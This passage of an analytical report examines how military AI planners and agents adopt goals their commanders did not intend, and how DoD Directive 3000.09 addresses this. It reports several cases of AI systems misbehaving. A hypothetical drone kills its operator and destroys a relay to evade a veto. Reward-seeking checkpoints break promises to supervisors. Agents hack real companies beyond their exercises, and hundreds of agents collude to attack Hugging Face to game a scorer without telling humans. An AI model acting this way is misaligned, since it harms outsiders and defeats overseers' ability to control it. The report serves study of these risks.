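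Davidovic contrasts language-model agents with classical planners, which need a hierarchy of goals in advance. An agent ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector could create subgoals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. Programmers of older command software also had to anticipate what the system should look for. If a commander learned mid-operation that one of several trucks might hold a hostage, he or she could not simply add "find the hostage" as a goal. An agent could take that instruction and start redirecting sensors.

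McKenney and Ruml's simulated ship began patrolling although nobody had listed patrolling as a goal, so the contrast is a little too sharp. But a language model can adopt a wider range of goals, including almost any that fits in a sentence, so nobody can review them all before launch. Its goals are written in plain language, which an officer can read more easily than the numbers in a learned policy, although the text may leave out what actually drove the choice.

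Davidovic also worries about who decides when to consult a human. Older systems do so at fixed thresholds. With an agent, she argues, even an explicit rule about when to ask depends on the model's interpretation of it. She is right about rules given to the model as instructions, such as "consult the watch officer before any significant change of mission". But designers can also use ordinary code outside the model to block every weapon command until an operator approves it, and then the model's interpretation makes no difference. This works because code can recognize a command to fire. It can't easily recognize a significant change of mission, so it is harder to enforce human approval for a choice of goal than for a choice of target.

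### How much designers leave to the model

Some systems use a language model without letting it set goals. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), a small model running locally only converts transcribed speech into a structured record, and conventional algorithms then allocate tasks among the drones. The design is this cautious because cloud-based models respond too slowly for supervising a swarm, and because a detail invented by the model could be catastrophic in flight.

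In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) have a language model write the robots' program as a behaviour tree, a branching structure that determines which action a robot takes next. A parser then checks the tree against a list of permitted actions. They tested eleven open models of 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the two strongest produced mostly well-formed trees and scored above 0.60 on BLEU, which measures textual overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap is weak evidence that a swarm would do what its commander meant, because a tree with "north" in place of "south" would lose very little of its score.

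The agent in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) has more freedom, since it manages the swarm in real time from a stated objective. Across six models and four kinds of mission, reliable long runs depended on typed tools, which are functions that accept only certain kinds of input. Smaller models struggled to sustain long missions without extra support. Typed tools and lists of permitted actions usefully limit what a machine can do at each step, but they limit its goals much less. A model that is allowed only to fly, look and follow can combine those actions into a search, an escort or the harassment of a fishing fleet.

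Military versions of this work are a few years old. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) lists COA-GPT, a 2024 program that uses a language model to generate and refine courses of action quickly. The paper also describes a framework for combat systems in which a language model responds to an unforeseen event by choosing which units and tasks need a new plan, based on each task's importance and urgency. This resembles the goal-management step of goal-driven autonomy, except that a language model replaces fixed priorities.

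### Orchestration software in the field

Orchestration software fuses sensor data and assigns tasks or targets to many weapons and vehicles. It doesn't need a language model. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces Ukraine's best-known system, Delta, to a digital map that volunteers drew up in 2016 to help soldiers in Donbas see what was in front of them. Developers added functions as needs arose during the war, including secure messaging, friend-or-foe identification, live video with AI analysis and tools that keep drones out of each other's way. Delta now combines data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot.

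Ukraine needs such software because it fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. According to CSIS, a strike by a small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Delta helps those people share information and coordinate. Nothing in this account suggests that Delta chooses a unit's goals.

The nearest US equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which uses software from Palantir. A Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record in March 2026. CSIS describes Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting, and contrasts it with software that plans missions and directs thousands of uncrewed vehicles in real time.

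Anduril's Lattice comes closer to forming goals. According to Davidovic's summary of the company's description, Lattice can recommend sending a drone for a closer look when its data are poor, and can task connected vehicles and weapons once a decision has been made. Recommending a closer look is a way of proposing a subgoal. Davidovic found no public evidence that a language-model agent runs Lattice. The Army is spreading Lattice quickly through a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to expand a command system built on it (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

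The systems CSIS describes in use today mostly gather information, match tasks to vehicles and support people who choose targets. Vendors' talk of "agentic warfare" suggests software that takes a goal and runs the fight, but CSIS dismisses much of this as "marketing noise". It holds that nobody has fielded a vehicle that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and names Russia's V2U as the closest. Later in the same paper, CSIS writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that judgment. CSIS also expects orchestration software to select and attack targets without an operator soon, which may prove right, and wants DoD to count such software as a weapon system.

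### What the Pentagon has ordered

Other governments have similar ambitions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions British trials of language models for training and intelligence and China's decision to make AI in military planning a national priority. The United States has published the most about its plans.

In January 2026 DoD, now using the name Department of War, issued an AI strategy with seven "pace-setting" projects (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Swarm Forge, is a competition that pairs elite combat units with technology developers to find, test and scale new ways of fighting with AI and against it. The strategy does not specify how much any swarm may decide on its own.

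Agent Network is more relevant to delegated planning. The strategy gives its scope as battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A later Department of War press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes a narrower role in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own, but this assurance doesn't cover goal setting. Someone or something must still decide which developments deserve a commander's attention and what the options are meant to achieve, and the department does not assign that job to a person in the release. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reported in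 June on an AI tool with the same promised speed and noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

The clearest official request for software that turns intent into tasks is a $100 million prize challenge (Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026)). The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, ran it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. They asked for an "orchestrator" that translates a commander's intent from speech, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. In this report's terms, the commander supplies the higher goals and the constraints, and the software fills in the subgoals.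 Donovan also wanted the human to understand at all times what the system is doing and why, which is hard to achieve with a fleet. Speech input is difficult because soldiers want their hands on a weapon and battlefields are loud, but the company Primordial says it has field-tested voice-controlled drones with Army special operators (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Thunderforge, an earlier project of the Defense Innovation Unit, is aimed at headquarters staffs. In March 2025 the unit chose Scale AI to lead the prototype, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). The commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific were to use it first. According to the contract announcement, quoted by the technology news site MeriTalk, AI agents would simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". Because the agents would both refine the plans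 and test them in simulation, a false assumption about the enemy could go unnoticed in both steps.

Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to bring together the purchase and use of uncrewed systems. He announced it on 30 September 2026 and set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team wants the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 and plans to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January, according to the memo Vincent obtained. The approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly, and it does not address who sets their goals. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would create a robotics command that is also responsible for doctrine and joint training (Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons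 Rules*). If that text became law, that command would be a natural place to decide how far an officer may delegate the setting of goals.

In the January strategy, which bears on all these projects, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. He also ordered that new models reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Experiments with simulated crises suggest that switching models can change the resulting plan.

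### What models choose in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In each turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions, described in words, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

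Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, which it did once. No model picked one of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a time limit. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The number of games is small, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. The pattern is still a warning for orchestrator designers, because Donovan wants commanders to include timing in their orders. A phrase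 like "by noon" might change which objectives a planner treats as acceptable, as well as its schedule.

The models also gave weight to goals beyond the disputed territory. Playing against a copy of itself, Claude recognized that the two sides were in a dangerous spiral, then launched a large nuclear campaign anyway. It said that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". A human strategist might reason the same way, and some of Payne's scenarios encouraged this reasoning by making an ally's trust depend on firmness. But a commander who had asked only for the territory would have wanted to know that the model was also trying to protect a reputation for resolve.

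*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used written scenarios instead of a game and collected far more data. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly. A headquarters that replaced its model every few months could therefore get a planner with different inclinations each time, even if its orders stayed the same.

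When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched on only 43% of the prompts. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options before each run and used a setting that makes answers vary, so this figure mixes randomness with sensitivity to the order of the options. Either would be a problem for a staff that asked once and acted on the answer. The answers also varied with the country the model was advising, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The experiment does not show whether this reflects a sensible reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype.

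Earlier studies had similar findings. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models that Rivera and colleagues tested in 2024 escalated, sometimes suddenly, in wargames among fictional nations. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

These results don't measure how often a fielded planner would escalate. The models in the games played or advised heads of state, while an orchestrator assigns boats and drones under a commander's constraints, with staff who can object. Newer models have replaced those that Payne tested. His game also required a winner, which may be enough to explain why no model made concessions. Models might choose differently if the commander's intent favored a quiet outcome. The games can still reveal sensitivities that nobody would want in a planner. If a deadline or different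 wording changes a model's choice in a game, its developers should have to show that this doesn't happen in the fielded system.

### Choosing from a machine's menu

The usual answer to such worries is that the machine only proposes options and a person decides. How much this protects the commander's goal depends on which options the person sees. Suppose the convoy agent drafts four responses to the fast boats, ranks them by the chance that every merchant ship arrives undamaged and on time, and shows the watch officer the top three. The estimates in this example are invented.

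| Response | Undamaged | Undamaged and on time | Shots fired | Shown to the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the boats ten miles out | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Screen the convoy closely | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Send the helicopter low over the boats | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Hold the convoy back until a drone identifies the boats | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | No |

The commander asked for undamaged ships and as little fighting as possible. Holding the convoy back would best meet both aims, but the officer never sees that option. The officer sensibly picks the close screen, which has the lowest risk of shooting of the three options offered, and the log records a human decision. Punctuality was never part of the commander's intent. The agent added it, perhaps because the shipping schedule was in its data, and the officer approved the plan without knowing it was built around that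 goal.

Jensen and colleagues warn that language models could influence the analysis and choices put before leaders in nuclear decisions. This could happen even though all but two of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. If a model that never chooses concessions also left them out when drafting options, a leader would get a list with no way to back down. Whether models do this is an open question, because Payne's study and the one by Jensen and colleagues both had models choose from a fixed list, which is only indirect evidence of what options they would draft.

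The shaping can begin before there are any options. Davidovic points out that data fusion often determines why one target was hit and not another, and concludes that when agents do this work, human judgment there has no real effect. That conclusion is too strong when an officer has time and independent information, because the officer can then ask what each option is meant to achieve, which options the software discarded, and why the convoy can't wait. An officer who has a minute to answer probably can't. Software that displays the goal behind each option and the best option it rejected would help that officer more than a fourth way of keeping to the schedule.

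## When a machine adopts a goal its commander did not want

In the convoy example, nothing malfunctioned, but the planning agent added punctuality to its commander's aims, so the watch officer never saw the safest option. Unwanted goals arise in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. The stated objective may omit something the commander cares about. Training may have produced a different objective from the stated one. The machine may adopt a subgoal that helps with its task but that the commander forbade or never imagined. Several machines, each doing its own job, may together produce a result that was not the goal of any of them.

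### An objective that leaves something out

Suppose engineers train the patrol vessel by giving it a point for each merchant ship that arrives undamaged. The commander also wants no more fighting than necessary, but the engineers leave that out because it is hard to score. The vessel can raise its score by driving away every boat that comes near the convoy, including fishing boats, and more capable software would only do this more thoroughly.

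Military researchers have dealt with a milder version of this problem. In simulated F-16 dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI agents won all five contests against human pilots. But Defense News (2024) reported that nobody had yet trained the agents to respect weapons engagement zones, combat training rules or the safety guidelines that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The wins therefore did not show that the agents could beat pilots while following those rules.

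DARPA and the Air Force then let the agents fly a real F-16 with safety pilots aboard. Over 21 test flights, the agents learned the rules, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI agents go nose-to-nose with human pilots in real-world dogfight*. The aircraft flew defensively at first and gradually went on the attack, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The safety pilots never had to take over (AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*). Engineers could make this repair because air forces have written down how pilots must behave in a practice dogfight, but nobody has a complete list of what a commander would object to in an encounter with four unidentified boats.

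### The drone that killed its operator in a thought experiment

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London what became the best-known story about an armed machine with a badly chosen objective. The simulated test he described never took place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reprints the society's account of his remarks. In his story, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. The drone got points for destroying sites, so it missed out on points whenever the operator refused a strike. It killed the operator, he said, because that person "was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications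 tower that carried the operator's orders.

After the story went viral, the society added a correction on 2 June, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) and Navy Times (2023) reported that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that.

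The story is therefore an argument about incentives, not evidence that a drone has ever done this or of how often one would. Suppose ten missile sites are worth 10 points each, and the operator refuses permission to attack three of them. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and attacking every site earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the second figure to 50, but destroying the tower and attacking every site still earns 100, so the drone still has an incentive to evade the veto. Designers could remove that incentive by also awarding 10 points for holding fire after a refusal. The drone might then propose targets that the operator was likely to reject, since a rejection would earn as much as an attack.

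The story also does not explain how the drone could fire on its operator if every strike needed a human's approval. The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters, and why its designers relied on lost points instead of geofencing, which would have put friendly forces off limits. The story only works if the drone treats silence as permission. If its weapon had stayed locked until it received a "go", it could not have killed the operator in this way, and destroying the tower would have been pointless because silence would have counted as a refusal.

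Some real systems may have to do something similar to keep operating when jamming cuts the link. Suppose the patrol vessel must ask permission before leaving its station, but may decide for itself when it is out of contact. If it scores better when it decides for itself, training could lead it to linger behind headlands where reception is poor. It would then be escaping supervision without harming anyone, and its officers might blame the terrain for the lost contact.

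### A system that learned the wrong objective

A complete objective doesn't guarantee that a trained system will pursue it. In one experiment, a program was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. If every attacker in the patrol vessel's training came from the coast, the vessel could learn to stop any boat coming from that direction. It would get perfect scores in the simulator, but in service it would stop the fishing fleet every morning and ignore an attacker approaching from the open sea.

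In training, a model's reward on every task depends on the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The model may therefore learn to do what it predicts the grader will reward, a tendency known as reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows how strongly the model follows the grader rather than the company leaders.

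In one test, researchers had checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are versions saved during training, promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool. The model then found that it could not finish its task without the tool. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

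The grader's influence also grew, on average, in 14 coding evaluations where only programming style was at stake. The influence of other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not simply become more obedient. In a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that a second model trained to cheat changed much less.

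These o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaves. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, perhaps by making honesty more prominent. The comparison between the two copies is more reliable than either percentage alone.

The finding makes it riskier for commanders to judge a machine by how it behaves in exercises, as they judge lieutenants. A reward-seeking patrol vessel might hold its fire in an exercise because the umpires penalize shooting, so its restraint would be little evidence of what it would do in a strait with no umpires.

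### Useful steps that nobody authorized

Even a machine with the right objective may pursue it by means its commander would reject. The patrol vessel could identify the four boats sooner by watching their harbour from inside another country's territorial waters, or it could switch off its own transponder and approach them unnoticed. Either step might help the convoy. The commander may not have thought to forbid it, or the software may interpret a ban as not applying.

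Civilian AI agents did similar things in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Their instructions did not specify which systems were in bounds.

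Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had a similar name. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the task history, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

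This resembles a fault in the explanation step of goal-driven autonomy, where an agent infers the cause of an unexpected event. The task seems to have influenced the inference. Similarly, a patrol vessel ordered to stop attackers might classify the four boats as attackers, while a system without those orders would classify them as unknown.

Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, so pursuing that task too narrowly was enough to harm outsiders. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict real behaviour.

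A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant each to work in isolation. Some exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

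The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the exercise was scored. Their subgoals were roughly to pass the exercise, convince the scorer, learn how the scorer worked, and break into a company that might hold a clue. Each subgoal served the one before it, but the last had almost nothing to do with what OpenAI had asked for. The break-in also rested on a mistake, because the agents had found an answer that would have passed but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

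Many agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Unlike lieutenants under mission command, the agents took the initiative without reporting it.

METR's investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. The overall pattern is better supported than the exact counts of motives. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

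### Outcomes that no single machine chose

No single agent planned an attack by 700 agents. Of 533 agents already active on the shared message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. In many cases other agents had recruited them for this, sometimes with considerable pressure, although the exercise did not tell agents to help each other.

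Unwanted outcomes can also occur when every machine keeps to its own task. Suppose a drone descends to photograph the four boats while the patrol vessel moves to shield the convoy and the helicopter flies towards the harbour. Each move is reasonable by itself, but the boats' crews see three military machines closing in, and one crew opens fire. The commander wanted as little fighting as possible, but no machine had the task of keeping the whole encounter calm.

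*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how responsibility can be lost in this way. The researchers had Claude models write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so software that kept to the budget could treat only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 had sepsis. The researchers wanted to know which goal the models would give up.

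They compared an agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. The table shows how many percentage points lower the sepsis detection rate was for the team's software.

| Model | Shortfall of the team |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 |

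Across all five models, a lone agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference was about 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

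Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. In the convoy, a comparable lead would be responsible for restraint across the escort and could order the helicopter to turn back.

Two results are reasons not to apply the sepsis figures elsewhere. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference on that task than on the sepsis task. In addition, all five models came from one company. A force could not infer how a fleet would behave from testing one drone's software, but it also could not assume that the fleet would be worse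 by any particular amount.

The hospital agents stayed within their assignments and left a danger for someone else to deal with, while the OpenAI agents went outside theirs to help one another cheat. An order to stick to the assigned task would have been right for the OpenAI agents but would have made the hospital teams worse.

### How much of this applies to weapons

None of these cases involved a fielded weapon, and a sceptic could argue that military systems are much narrower. The Naval Research Laboratory's underwater vehicle, for example, could not choose to break into a company, or even switch off a transponder, unless someone had listed that option. This is a good argument about such systems, but it addresses only some of the worries.

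| Source of the unwanted goal | Hand-written goals | Policy trained by reward | Language-model planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective omits something | Possible | Possible | Possible, but the model may fill some gaps |
| Training produced a different objective | Not without learning | Possible | Possible |
| Unauthorized subgoal | Only a listed goal at the wrong time | Possible within its available actions | Widest range |
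| Interaction between machines | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A hand-written list of goals can leave out something the commander wants, just as the risk limit in the Boston Harbor simulation left out risks that arose after planning. A wrong explanation can also trigger a listed goal at the wrong moment, and several machines can together frighten a coastguard crew even if each one is predictable. Language-model planners can infer many ordinary human concerns that an engineer forgot to list, but they can also devise subgoals that no engineer would have included.

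Engineering can block many of the worst outcomes whatever the machine's goal. Ordinary code can keep a weapon locked, and a navigation computer can keep a vessel out of forbidden waters. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents. These barriers work only if someone builds and checks them correctly. A patrol vessel also has to work among other people's ships, so engineers can limit what it does but can't isolate it.

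Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for armed forces, because they may well order their agents to attack. The confusion between simulation and reality also matters to them, because they rehearse with the same software they use in war. A planning agent that mistook a real strait for a simulated one could accept risks that its commander would not.

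Finding and repairing a bad objective also takes time. The F-16 agents began test flights in December 2022 and did not face a human pilot in the air until September 2023. Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, that in military AI "speed wins". His 30-day deadline for fielding new models leaves far less time. A language model that helps a staff write orders does not need flight tests, but the staff would still need to find out which of the commander's unstated wishes it fails to follow.

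## What DoD Directive 3000.09 regulates and what it leaves out

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They cover lethal and non-lethal weapons, from design to use in combat. The strictest requirements depend on whether a weapon selects and attacks targets without an operator, so a machine could change its goals many times in one mission without triggering them. A language model that helps a staff write orders may fall outside the rules altogether, even if those orders lead to an attack.

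### Human judgment and the limits of an attack

The directive's central requirement is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the military uses the weapon.

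The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what targets. That works reasonably well for the radar-hunting Harpy, whose goal cannot change after launch. But if a weapon can change its own task, the commander may have evaluated a mission that the weapon is no longer carrying out.

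Another requirement partly covers this problem. Testing, training and doctrine must provide enough confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. If an enemy has jammed its link to the operator, it can't get that input and must end the engagement.

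These limits apply to engagements, meaning attacks on targets. The directive sets no equivalent limit on what an armed machine does between attacks. If the patrol vessel escorting the convoy spends an hour investigating a fishing boat, or goes much farther from the merchant ships than its commander wants, it has not exceeded these limits.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

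Before development, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. Among other things, they verify that the weapon will leave room for human judgment, that it will keep its attacks within the intended limits, and that its method of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and things other than the targets. Before fielding, they want evidence that the finished weapon and its crews meet the standard. Monitoring must also be in place to catch changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause it to fail. Neither checklist covers which goals the weapon may adopt or abandon.

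Four kinds of weapon need no senior review. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Exempt weapon | Example | What could end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A missile that homes in on a ship an operator chose | A mode in which it is meant to select its own targets |
| Supervised weapon that defends a base or crewed vessel against sudden or massed attack | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Removing the operator's ability to stop it |
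| Supervised weapon that defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle | A gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from drones | Using it to attack instead of to defend |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment | A device that disables a boat's electronics | Using it against people |

The two defensive exemptions cover only materiel targets, which roughly means equipment. If the commander lets the patrol vessel fire by itself on explosive drone boats while the watch officer can still stop it, the vessel probably qualifies, because the merchant ships have crews and the attack leaves little time. Whether it qualifies is less clear if the boats have people aboard, because the directive does not explain how to treat crewed equipment. At radar range, the vessel's sensors may not be able to distinguish crewed boats from drone boats.

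The vessel's choice of task can also weaken the case for treating it as defensive. The exemption fits a gun that stays beside the convoy better than the same gun on a vessel that chooses to meet the boats ten miles out. The weapon and its firing rules haven't changed, but the vessel's new subgoal has taken it out of the situation that justified the exemption.

Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing, a legal review and a design that allows appropriate human judgment. Acquisition officials must also document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding, so a later investigator should be able to find out who decided it was exempt.

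In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. Only the four officials who would otherwise conduct the reviews can request a waiver. The waiver does not cover the duties to test the weapon, check its legality and leave room for human judgment, because these are in other parts of the directive. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a provision on autonomous-weapons waivers among the notable AI measures in Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026.

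### Changes since 2012, and the critics

DoD first issued the directive in 2012. The 2023 revision expanded it from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart, a set of AI ethics principles and a working group that advises on which weapons need senior review. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the revision imposed no major new limits, and Lawfare also judged it much the same in substance as the original.

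In the 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, an autonomous weapon attacks without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 text drops the word "human", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so a target chosen only by software does not count as selected by an operator. If a program could be an operator, a missile directed by a planning agent would count as semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

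Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticized the 2023 revision as an inadequate response to the dangers and no substitute for binding international rules. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the update seemed designed to make it easier to add such weapons to the arsenal.

Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said one purpose of the update was to clarify the directive's language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would read it the same way, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). A spokesperson described a different aim, saying the directive exists so that DoD can field autonomous weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law" if it needs them.

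These accounts are compatible. Program managers who know which approvals they need can field a weapon sooner, and they may also test it better. The critics are right that a policy the department can rewrite or waive does not bind it as a treaty would bind a state. The official defence is harder to assess, because the same spokesperson, quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers have ever asked what goals a weapon might form.

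### Where goals enter the text

The directive's glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target or a specific group of targets for engagement. It has no entry for choosing a mission or a goal. A machine's goals still matter in a few parts of the directive, usually because they might lead to the wrong attack.

The most important of these is the unintended engagement, which the Department of Defense defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If the patrol vessel adopts the goal of keeping every boat away and fires on a fishing crew, the attack is an unintended engagement whatever reasoning led to it, but there is no engagement if the vessel frightens the crew off their fishing grounds without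 firing.

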